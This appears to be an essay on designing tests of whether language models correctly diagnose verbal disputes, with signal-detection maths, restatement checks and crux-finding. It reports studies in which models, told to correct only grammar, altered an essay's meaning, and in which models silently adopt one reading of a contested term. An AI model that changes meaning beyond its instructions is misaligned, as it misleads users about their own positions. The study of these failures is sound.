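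The remaining disagreement that an answer key should give is less obvious. Plunkett and Sundell discuss a radio debate over whether a list of the 20th century's greatest athletes should include the racehorse Secretariat. They take the immediate topic to be how to use "athlete", and suggest that the speakers care about it because they differ over whether horses deserve that kind of recognition. Similarly, a couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car, but the argument is still about Subarus. A strict key would accept only "how to use 'athlete'". Also accepting the difference over recognition seems fairer, since the speakers probably do disagree about that.

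Philosophers dispute how many arguments are metalinguistic negotiations. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that they are less common than Plunkett and Sundell assume, and that their account doesn't explain why speakers would be unaware of what they are communicating. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. A test designer can avoid much of this controversy by giving the word visible consequences, for example by placing it in a law or contract. The answer then doesn't depend on a theory of what the speakers were tacitly doing.

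Science has consequential verbal disputes too. Some tumours stop growing for a time, and cancer biologists disagree about how to use "dormancy" and "quiescence" to describe this. Francq (2026), in *When Verbal Disputes Matter*, argues that the dispute is verbal in the standard sense, because no disagreement about the biology remains once researchers fix what the two terms mean. The dispute still hinders communication within and between disciplines, makes research harder to coordinate, and affects what students, clinicians and the public learn. It also reflects a difference in values, since keeping a discipline's own usage can conflict with having one standard for every field.

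The same two words could also appear in a substantive dispute. A tumour may stay the same size because its cells have stopped dividing, or because they divide and die at equal rates. The difference matters for treatment, since many standard drugs mainly kill dividing cells. Suppose two oncologists disagree about which is happening in a patient, and one says "quiescent" while the other says "dormant". A model that has learned that researchers in the field often argue over terminology might dismiss this dispute as verbal, so pairing it with a verbal dispute over the same words would make a good test.

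### When the parties can drop the word

Even when the meaning of a word matters, the parties to a dispute may do better to argue without the word. Chalmers makes this point about "physicalism". If two philosophers still disagree after distinguishing the word's senses, they probably disagree about something like which thesis is more important, and they can argue about that directly. More generally, he advises asking what role we want a thing to play and what could play it, and caring less about which candidate deserves the name.

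The speakers in the waterboarding debate could follow this advice by asking whether interrogators may ever waterboard a prisoner, and how much suffering a state may inflict to get information. If they agree that interrogators must never do it, they have much less to argue about. If they disagree, their dispute is moral, and they can argue it without using the word "torture".

Replacing the disputed word doesn't always work. A court that has to apply a law against "torture" can't substitute another word, and cancer biologists need some shared term for their textbooks. When a dispute may be verbal, Chalmers suggests asking, "what turns on this?" A good diagnosis should include an answer to that question and an assessment of whether the parties could settle the matter without the word.

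A designer can test this with two versions of the wholly verbal dispute between Amir and Beth, who agree that their online service had a single 25-minute outage but disagree about whether the service is "reliable". In one version, their contract promises a refund for any month in which the service is not "reliable". In the other, it promises a refund for any outage longer than 20 minutes. Both versions mention a contract and a refund, but the meaning of "reliable" affects the refund only in the first. The designer should report how often the model dismisses the dispute as merely verbal in the first version, and how often it wrongly claims that the dispute has practical consequences in the second.

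### Counting false alarms

The more basic mistake is calling a dispute verbal when it is at least partly substantive. To measure it, a test needs many disputes of that kind. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 disputes are wholly verbal, and a model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. It would flag 90 disputes correctly and 180 wrongly.

| | Model says "verbal" | Model says "not verbal" | Total |
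|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not wholly verbal | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 disputes that the model flags as verbal (33%) are verbal. The other 180 are substantive disagreements. False alarms outnumber correct flags, even though the model seems accurate, because there are nine times as many substantive disagreements as verbal disputes.

In general, let π be the share of disputes that are verbal, *H* the hit rate (the share of verbal disputes that the model catches) and *F* the false-alarm rate (the share of other disputes that it wrongly flags). The share of flags that are right is

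π*H* / (π*H* + (1 − π)*F*)

With the same *H* and *F*, this figure rises to 82% if half of the disputes are verbal and falls to 4% if one in a hundred is. Nobody knows what share of disputes are verbal in ordinary conversation, and the share surely differs between a philosophy seminar and a murder trial. A benchmark should therefore report *H* and *F* separately, so that users can calculate the figure for their own setting.

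Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. The model in the example gets 810 of the 1,000 disputes right, or 81%. A model that never calls a dispute verbal would get 90%, even though it would miss every verbal dispute.

### Bias and poor discrimination

A model may raise false alarms, labelling real disputes "verbal", because it can't distinguish the two kinds of dispute, or because it can but applies the label too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates these explanations. It treats the model as if it scored how verbal each dispute seems and applied the label whenever the score passed a threshold.

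Suppose that scores for disputes that are not wholly verbal follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for verbal disputes follow the same distribution shifted up by *d′* ("d-prime"). The shift *d′* measures discrimination, also called sensitivity. The threshold is *t*, and *z*(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies.

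- The false-alarm rate is the share of the lower distribution above *t*, so *t* = −*z*(*F*). With *F* = 0.20, the threshold is 0.84.
- The hit rate is the share of the upper distribution above *t*, so *d′* − *t* = *z*(*H*). With *H* = 0.90, this is 1.28.

Adding the two gives *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. A model that guessed at random would score zero.

The threshold can move while *d′* stays the same. The table compares the original model with a stricter one and with one that discriminates less well. The last column again assumes that 10% of disputes are verbal.

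| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 33% |
| Same discrimination, stricter threshold | 68% | 5% | 2.12 | 60% |
| Poorer discrimination, same hit rate | 90% | 61% | 1.00 | 14% |

These models need different remedies. Instructing the original model to say "verbal" only when the evidence is strong might turn it into the stricter one. The same instruction would do much less for the model with a *d′* of 1.00, which would have to get better at telling verbal disputes from real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would catch only 26% of verbal disputes.

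A common measure of bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. It is zero when the model misses verbal disputes at the same rate as it wrongly flags others, and negative when it leans towards "verbal". The original model's *c* is −0.22, a mild lean, yet two-thirds of its flags are wrong. When verbal disputes are rare, even a threshold with *c* = 0 flags too many disputes. If both mistakes are equally bad and 10% of disputes are verbal, the most accurate threshold is *d′*/2 + ln(9)/*d′*, or about 2.10. At that threshold, the model would flag 67 disputes, of which 51 would be verbal, and would miss 49 other verbal disputes. Whether that is better depends on whether dismissing a real disagreement is worse than letting people argue over a word.

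Estimating *F* takes a fair number of items. If a model wrongly flags 10 out of 50 substantive disputes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 31%, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly careful model from a careless one. Asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no lets the designer apply several thresholds to the same answers and check whether *d′* stays about the same.

### Why verbal disputes alone are not enough

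A test that contains only verbal disputes measures *H* but not *F*. On such a test, the original model and the poorer discriminator in the table above would tie at 90%, and the stricter model would come last at 68%, although it is right far more often when it answers "verbal". Training models on such a test would directly reward over-diagnosis. Allen and Groth's call for cases with no disagreement about meaning is therefore important.

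An argument over whether Oswald acted alone is easy to recognise as substantive, so a low false-alarm rate on such items is weak evidence that a model can recognise real disagreements in general. Harder items include disputes in which the speakers define a word differently but would disagree on either definition, and disputes that are partly verbal, like Anna and Ben's. A designer should report a separate false-alarm rate for each of these groups, because a single average could hide failures on the harder ones.

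### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how often language models call substantive disputes verbal, or how often they dismiss consequential verbal disputes as merely verbal. The claim that models over-diagnose verbal disputes is therefore a conjecture, based partly on evidence from related tasks and partly on general tendencies that could plausibly lead models to over-diagnose.

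The closest measurements concern ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that when models were asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. They were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions, especially without any accompanying text. The paper interprets this as a bias towards seeing ambiguity, but the models may also be poor at telling the two kinds of question apart. For example, a model that was right about 70% of ambiguous questions and 50% of clear ones would have a sensitivity (*d′*) of only 0.52.

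One model in the study had the opposite tendency, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. It rarely called a question ambiguous and was also bad at telling which ones were (*d′* between about 0.2 and 0.7). Because models differ in this way, over-diagnosis should not be treated as something they all do.

Giving the models retrieved passages didn't help them recognise ambiguous questions, and some models got worse at it. *Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that the passages acted mainly as a cue that a question had an answer, which made models more likely to call it clear. Background material could have a similar effect in a test of disputes. To check, a designer could add a paragraph irrelevant to the diagnosis and see whether the verdicts change.

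Models may label too many questions ambiguous because they confuse having several correct answers with having several meanings. "Which city is in France?" has many correct answers but only one relevant meaning. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) criticises existing detection methods for treating a variety of candidate answers as a sign of ambiguity, which leads them to ask needless clarifying questions. It proposes calling a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation.

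A similar confusion could arise in disputes. If one critic praises a film for its acting and another condemns it for its plot, a model might conclude that they mean different things by "good", when they may only be giving different reasons. But the proposed remedy would not work for disputes, because it assumes that both answers are valid, and the parties to a substantive dispute deny this. "Oswald acted alone" and "Oswald did not act alone" can't both be true under a single interpretation because one of them is false.

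Tests on hidden disagreements also provide some indirect evidence. Nine models listed the hidden disagreements they saw in the dialogues of *Illusion of Alignment*. Their precision was only 20% to 36%, though every dialogue contained some hidden disagreements.

### Hedging, false balance and agreeableness

A model that calls a dispute verbal can tell both sides that they are right, each in their own sense. A model that tends to hedge, or to avoid displeasing anybody, might therefore call too many disputes verbal. This explanation is plausible, but the available evidence does not show that models hedge in general.

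In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), human raters' most common complaint about AI answers to political questions was that they were one-sided, rather than too balanced. The rate of this complaint ranged from 45% to 60% depending on the type of response, and was 45% even for responses in the balanced group. Raters also complained of false balance, which means treating both sides as possibly right when the evidence favours one. These ratings don't show whether a model had mistaken a substantive dispute for a verbal one.

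Agreeableness is the least tested of these explanations. A designer could test it by presenting the same substantive dispute in two versions, one in which an outsider asks for a diagnosis and one in which Beth herself tells the model that she hates arguing with Amir and hopes it was all a misunderstanding. The facts about the outage are the same in both, so the false-alarm rate should be too. If the rate is higher in Beth's version, the model is responding to what she hopes to hear.

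### The opposite failure

Models can also overlook a conflict or settle it without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of opposing personas in a single prompt, such as a bold risk-taker and a cautious risk-avoider, with neither given priority. The models then did ordinary tasks, such as advising on whether to bet a day's income at the races. In separate runs, the researchers asked them directly whether the two personas were compatible.

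| Response | Asked directly | During a task |
|---|---|---|
| States that the personas are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions a tension without stating this | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no tension | 4% | 50% |

Models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of direct checks and half of the task responses. They stated outright that the personas were incompatible in 33% of direct checks and 7% of task responses. The gap is large on either standard, but comparing 96% with 7% mixes the loose standard with the strict one.

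The task responses often took a side. When prompts assigned both personas, 45% of responses followed one persona, 30% offered a compromise, 23% presented the two views separately and 2% refused. Of the compromises, 35% still leaned towards one persona, but this figure is uncertain because it rose to 54% when a different model judged the responses.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise the conflict and often fail to disclose it. But the direct checks are weaker evidence of recognition than the 96% figure suggests. The researchers chose all eight pairs of personas because they conflict, so a model that reported a tension in every pair, conflicting or not, would have done just as well. The figure also includes responses that raised a tension and then dismissed it. Adding compatible pairs, such as a quantitative analyst and an introvert, would show how much of the 96% came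 from distinguishing conflicting pairs from compatible ones and how much came from a bias towards reporting tension.

The five models were small or mid-sized, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and a conflict between instructions is not a verbal dispute. Still, the study shows how much a result can depend on whether the model is asked about the problem. Similarly, *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models recognised ambiguity when asked to judge it but rarely asked a clarifying question about it. The same model could therefore over-diagnose verbal disputes when asked to diagnose them and overlook them during other tasks.

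*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that overlooking ambiguity causes its own problems. The paper uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally debate its meaning. For example, a manager might ask which applicant is the most "qualified", which could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. The model may pick one of these without saying so and name a candidate as if the question had a single correct answer.

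In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible, for example, is a borderline case, and that a yes-or-no answer hides this from the reader. They also describe an experiment in which several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to guide its models. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as "humanity's benefit". The experimenters treated such disagreement mainly as inconsistency to reduce, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the phrase has several defensible readings.

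Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples and does not measure how often ambiguity collapse happens. They accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that doing so is not always harmful. Their argument does identify a mistake that tests on verbal disputes should look for. If a model silently adopts Amir's meaning of "reliable", it will tell Beth she is wrong about the service, even though she and Amir agree about everything that happened to it.

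The waterboarding debate is a good test item for both kinds of failure. One model might answer that the speakers only define "torture" differently and have nothing left to discuss. Another might adopt the United Nations definition without mentioning the alternative and judge one speaker correct. That definition may be better, but the model has taken a side in the negotiation while appearing to report a fact. To see which mistake a model makes, a designer could ask it to diagnose the dispute in one run and to summarise the debate for a legislative committee in another. A marker would check whether the model gives both definitions in its summary and explains what depends on the choice between them.

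## Checking that restatements without the disputed word keep each side's meaning

The elimination test compares what the parties say once they stop using the disputed word, so its result depends on how accurate the restatements are. A restatement that leaves something out can hide a real dispute, and one that adds something can create one where there was none. Two people who apply the test to their own argument can correct each other's restatements, but a language model often has only a transcript, so a tester has to check what it writes.

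### The free will dispute, restated

Suppose Cora says that free will is compatible with determinism and Ivan says that it isn't. When someone asks them what free will is, they give the two definitions in Chalmers's example. Cora says it is "the ability to do what one wants", and Ivan says it is "the ability to ultimately originate one's choices". The simplest way to restate their positions is to put these definitions in place of the disputed words:

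- Cora: Even if determinism were true, people could do what they want.
- Ivan: If determinism were true, nobody would ultimately originate their choices.

These sentences don't contradict each other, so the model has to check whether each speaker also accepts the other's sentence. Suppose both do, and they also agree about everything that might follow. For example, both think that wrongdoers in a deterministic world could deserve criticism but could never deserve to suffer. Then the restatements are faithful, and the dispute is verbal. I will call this the *verbal case*.

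In the *punishment case*, Cora and Ivan give the same definitions but disagree about what wrongdoers deserve. Each is trying to describe the ability that a wrongdoer needs in order to deserve to suffer, and would change their mind about free will if they changed their mind about that. A faithful pair of restatements would be:

- Cora: Even if determinism were true, wrongdoers could deserve to suffer for what they did.
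- Ivan: If determinism were true, no wrongdoer could deserve to suffer for what they did.

These two sentences express a real disagreement without mentioning free will. The earlier pair would be a bad restatement here because it omits what the speakers disagree about, even though it uses their own definitions. Other people's disputes over free will are about something else. Chalmers mentions John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, for whom it matters more whether anyone could have acted otherwise. A model therefore can't work out what is at issue from the definitions alone.

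### Five ways to fail

| Failure | Bad restatement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Cora: "People could be in control of their choices." Ivan: "They couldn't." | In the verbal case, they seem to disagree about control, but they differ over "in control" just as they did over "free will". |
| Lost content | Cora: "People could do what they want." Ivan: "Nobody would ultimately originate their choices." | In the punishment case, the real dispute disappears. |
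| Added content | Cora: "People could do what they want, so wrongdoers could deserve to suffer." | In the verbal case, Cora doesn't believe this, and Ivan would reject it. |
| A change of subject | Cora: "Determinism is true." Ivan: "Determinism is false." | They were arguing about what would follow from determinism, and may both think it false. |
| Loaded wording | Ivan: "People would be mere puppets of the past." | In the verbal case, Cora agrees that people wouldn't originate their choices but would object to "puppets". |

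Loaded wording can also affect the model that wrote it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how ten models answered political questions worded to favour one side or the other. Changing only the contested terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. The questions were about political opinions, so these rates don't show how often a loaded restatement would change a model's diagnosis of a dispute. But a model that calls people "puppets" in a restatement may be influenced by that word when it then judges the dispute.

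### Why an exact paraphrase is the wrong standard

For Chalmers, the restated dispute needs to capture only some aspect of the original. In the punishment case, "Wrongdoers could deserve to suffer in a deterministic world" is a good answer because it states a real disagreement that is part of the argument, even though it is not a paraphrase of "Free will is compatible with determinism". A marker who insisted on equivalence would reject it and might accept "People could be in control of their choices", which is closer in meaning but useless for the test.

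How complete the restatements need to be depends on the model's conclusion. If the model classifies the dispute as substantive, a marker should mainly look for additions, since Cora and Ivan might disagree only about what the model added. If it classifies the dispute as wholly verbal, the marker should mainly look for omissions, since Cora and Ivan might disagree about something the model left out.

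Automatic measures of similarity have the same weakness as requiring a paraphrase. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats texts with similar numbers as similar in meaning. It would probably give the sentence about control a higher similarity score than the one about punishment.

### What models change when they rewrite

Embeddings are more useful for detecting whether models make changes that nobody asked for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used them to study essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku revised the first drafts using an expert's comments on each one. Their instructions ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar. The models changed the essays more than the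 students did in their own revisions, and tended to move them all in the same direction. Large shifts occurred even when the models were asked for minimal edits.

One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it dropped "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It also reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is a reason to think America is ready.

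The average shifts are weaker evidence of changed meaning than this example, because embeddings also change with style. The experts' comments may also have prompted some changes of content. But restating a position without its central word requires much more rewriting than correcting grammar, so there are more chances to change the meaning by mistake.

### Five checks

Each of the following checks can catch some bad restatements, but would let others through.

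| Check | What the tester does | A bad restatement that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Banned-word list | Searches for the disputed word and its listed relatives | "In control", if it isn't on the list |
| Endorsement | Asks Cora and Ivan whether the restatements are what they meant | "In control", which each accepts in their own sense |
| Blind matching | Asks a reader to work out which restatement belongs to which speaker | The two definitions in the punishment case, which are easy to match but incomplete |
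| New cases | Asks someone who has seen only the restatement to predict the speaker's verdicts | "Puppets", which is loaded but may still allow correct predictions |
| Chalmers's counterfactual test | Asks whether settling the restated question would settle the original one | "In control" again, because people who agreed about control would probably agree about free will |

### Banning the word

A program can find banned words, but someone has to choose which words to ban. If the list contains only "free" and "freely", the model can still use "up to us" or "of their own accord". If it also contains "will", because that is half of "free will", the model can't use "will" to form the future tense.

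In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with the game of Taboo, where a player describes a word without using certain other words. One Italian card banned the phrase *per la miseria*. Software that blocked anything resembling part of the phrase removed 2,171 items from the model's vocabulary, including common prepositions.

The study used 194 cards and two fairly small open models. With the banned words listed in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91% of the cards. gpt-oss-20b followed them on 97% when it reasoned before answering, but 72% when it didn't.

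Models may find a ban harder to obey when the banned word is the obvious one to use. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer, and banned the natural answer. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the model would give that answer without the ban. The probability *p* that it broke the ban roughly followed

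*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>2.95 − 2.76*P*<sub>0</sub></sup>)

The model used the banned word in 5% of samples when *P*<sub>0</sub> was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The higher figure may not apply to restatements, even though the disputed word is usually the natural one to use in a dispute. Unlike the one-word answers tested here, a restatement leaves room for a paraphrase.

A description can also avoid the banned wording but fail to convey the meaning. In Candussio and colleagues' study, people guessed the word from 31% of the models' descriptions. With a different set of cards, they guessed it from 85% of the descriptions that other people had written carefully and 95% of those that people had given spontaneously.

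The guessers did worst, at 23%, when the model's prompt just listed the banned words, and better, at 38%, when software blocked the words as the model wrote. Candussio and colleagues suggest that models told to avoid words become overcautious and give too little information. If larger models do the same, their restatements will tend to lose content. A tester could check this by comparing restatements written under such an instruction with ones where a program catches the disputed word and makes the model try again.

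### Asking the parties

The obvious judges of a restatement are the people whose position it restates. Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's view so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) cites this as a rule for anyone about to enter a debate. It works less well as a test of faithfulness, because people may also be grateful for a restatement that improves on what they meant.

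Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how closely people check what a model writes for them. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph, using the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

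Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The comparison left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions still made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it.

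Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either. In a further study, the shift towards extremity was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it (p = 0.08). The researchers reduced the shift to 3.4 points by having the model write several versions and choosing the one that other models predicted would distort the writer's position least. Writers preferred the AI version only 49% of the time with this step, compared with 59% without it. The more faithful text was less popular, which is a problem for any check that relies on writers' approval.

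These ratings measure readers' impressions, and some writers' own paragraphs may have understated their views. People in a real dispute might also check a restatement more carefully than participants in an online study would. But the results suggest that Cora and Ivan could each approve a restatement that makes them seem further apart than they are.

Models can also make people's views seem closer. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. Participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

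A tester can measure how reliable endorsements are by including some restatements with deliberate mistakes. In the verbal case, the tester could show Cora a version that adds the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If she approves it, her approval of the correct version is weak evidence that it keeps her meaning.

### Passing as someone who holds the view

A reader can match a restatement to its speaker from very little information. The word "originate" would identify Ivan's, even if the rest of the sentence were wrong. A harder test is whether a statement of a view could pass as one written by someone who holds it. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this the Ideological Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, supporters of each American party pretended to support the other,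 and people from both parties tried to identify the pretenders.

Brand and colleagues tested how well people could imitate their opponents' arguments, using readers' agreement rather than their guesses about who was pretending. They recruited 600 people from opposite sides of debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Other people then rated how far they agreed with each argument, without knowing which side its author was on. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with their own side's average genuine argument. The pass rate was 54% for vaccines, about 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

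When imitations were judged against genuine arguments, both groups passed 71% of the time. When an imitation instead had to be rated "agree" or "strongly agree", 71% of the non-vegans' imitations passed but only 32% of the vegans'. Vegans agreed strongly with nearly all arguments for veganism, while non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's arguments. A test of models therefore also needs genuine statements from each side for comparison, or it may penalise a model for restating a view whose holders give even genuine arguments lukewarm ratings.

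A model that can pass as someone who holds a view may still not state correctly what a particular person thinks. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, had GPT-4 Turbo imitate panellists on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. The model received an audience question and the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the imitations as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. Participants gave real answers lower ratings when the researchers attributed them to the wrong person, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

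Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers. The researchers examined 50 of these and found that 13 took a different position, which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations did. Authenticity ratings were almost unrelated to similarity of content (a correlation of −0.16).

GPT-4 Turbo had not seen the real answers, so it was guessing at them, not failing to restate them. A model with a transcript should do better. But readers who know only what sort of person Ivan is could make the same mistake. If a model gave him the views of a typical incompatibilist, they might be convinced even if his own view was unusual.

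### Predicting verdicts on new cases

A good restatement should help someone predict what the speaker would say about new cases. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to stay in a room, and she stays. She is doing what she wants, so someone who has read only the restatement of Cora's view would expect Cora to say that the woman stays of her own free will. If Cora denies it, the restatement has left out part of her meaning, perhaps a requirement that the wants be the woman's own. This check also catches restatements that only replace "free will" with a synonym such as "in control", because nobody could tell from that phrase alone that Cora and Ivan might disagree about the woman.

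A model could make the predictions. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a model a list of statements that a participant agreed or disagreed with, then has it answer a new question as that participant. A tester could replace the list with Cora's restatement and compare the model's answers with hers. The model should also make predictions without the restatement, since it may do well by guessing what most people would say.

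When a prediction is wrong, the case is a counterexample to the restatement. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether models can find and judge counterexamples to definitions of 20 ordinary concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. One counterexample to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it. Everyone who judged this counterexample accepted it.

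Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and Opus 4.5 judged the same ones. The human raters accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. The published figures make it possible to work out how the 300 human verdicts compared with the model's:

| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater accepts | 84 | 12 | 96 |
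| Human rater rejects | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The human rater agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances. If we treat the human verdicts as correct, Opus had a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.2 and a bias (*c*) of about −0.54, meaning that it could somewhat distinguish good counterexamples from bad ones but accepted them too readily.

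This bias does not show up in measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.33 between Opus and the individual human raters and 0.27 between pairs of human raters. By that measure, Opus agreed with the human raters about as much as they agreed with each other, even though it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples.

A model with the same bias would find fault with too many faithful restatements, but it could still save work. If it dismissed an objection to Cora's restatement, a tester might reasonably move on, and people could review only the objections it upheld.

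Opus's reasons would sometimes be unsuitable for checking restatements. Four of the five raters denied that children's make-believe without rules is a game. Opus called it one, citing psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Those sources may be relevant to what "game" means in English, but a restatement of Cora's position has to match how Cora uses a word, however unusual that use is.

Definitions can also be ambiguous. One defined accusing as saying that someone did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample and one rejected it. The fifth pointed out that the definition could require the speaker to say that the act was wrong, or only to report an act that was in fact wrong. A restatement with this kind of ambiguity could start a second verbal dispute.

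Repeatedly repairing definitions did little good. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of accuracy stopped rising after the second round. By Opus's lenient standard, the share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% to 9%, so most later repairs addressed problems that did not exist. Drucker and Mahowald found that the definitions increasingly became lists of special cases. These results are for older models, but they suggest that testers should compare a restatement after one or two corrections with later versions before assuming that more corrections help.

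### Asking what would settle the dispute

Chalmers's counterfactual test checks whether the restated question is the one the parties were arguing about. New cases can't show this, because they only show what a speaker means by a word. A tester can ask Cora whether she would still think free will compatible with determinism if she became convinced that no wrongdoer in a deterministic world could deserve to suffer. In the punishment case she would change her mind, so the question about wrongdoers is part of the dispute. In the verbal case she already believes this about wrongdoers, and it doesn't affect her view of free will. The test also detects the restatement that changes the subject to whether determinism is true, since neither speaker's view depends on that.

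Cora may be wrong about what would change her mind, and a model that answers for her may be wrong too. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* describes a way to measure the model's mistakes. A model, acting as either an observer or the poster, reads a post and a reply to it, then judges whether the reply would change the poster's view. The researchers compare its answers with human labels of whether the view changed, and report separately how often it correctly predicts a change and how often it predicts one that didn't happen. A model that often predicts changes that didn't happen would be a poor choice for the counterfactual test, because it would tend to count irrelevant questions as part of the dispute.

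## Measuring whether a model has found the crux

After restating both sides without the disputed word, a model still has to say what the dispute depends on. A *crux* is a question that the parties disagree on and whose answer could change at least one party's conclusion. A *double crux* is a crux for both parties.

The idea of a double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. Duncan Sabien first explained it publicly in the essay *Double Crux* (2017). In a chapter also called *Double Crux*, Alice wants to put more resources into space exploration, and Bob calls that a decadent waste. They do better to look at the beliefs behind their positions than to repeat them. Alice might think a colony on Mars could survive a disaster on Earth, and Bob might think it would always need supplies from Earth. If each would change sides on learning that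 they were wrong about this, they have found a double crux.

A double crux is close to the kind of question the elimination test is meant to find, but many disputes don't have one. For example, how often the bus company cancels buses is a crux for Anna but not for Ben, who would call the buses unreliable either way.

In a constructed dispute, the designer knows the crux and can check a model's answer against it. Real questions have no answer key, so researchers have measured how much the answer to a proposed crux would change people's beliefs, or checked whether the crux matches the points where different lines of reasoning diverge.

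### Value of information

Let U be the question that someone ultimately cares about, and *p* the probability they give to the answer "yes". Their uncertainty about U, in bits, is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when they are certain. Now let Q be a possible crux with a probability *q* of being answered "yes". After a "yes" the person would give U the probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, and after a "no" *p*<sub>0</sub>. The value of information is the expected fall in uncertainty about U from learning the answer to Q:

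VOI = *H*(*p*) − [*q* *H*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>)]

Suppose the person starts at 0.5 and will move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. The entropy is 1 bit before and 0.72 bits after either answer, so the value of information is about 0.28 bits.

A question has little value if the answer that would greatly change the person's view is unlikely. Suppose a "yes" would raise the person's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 but has only a 2% chance. A "no" would then lower it to about 0.49, and the value of information is only 0.015 bits.

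### CruxBench

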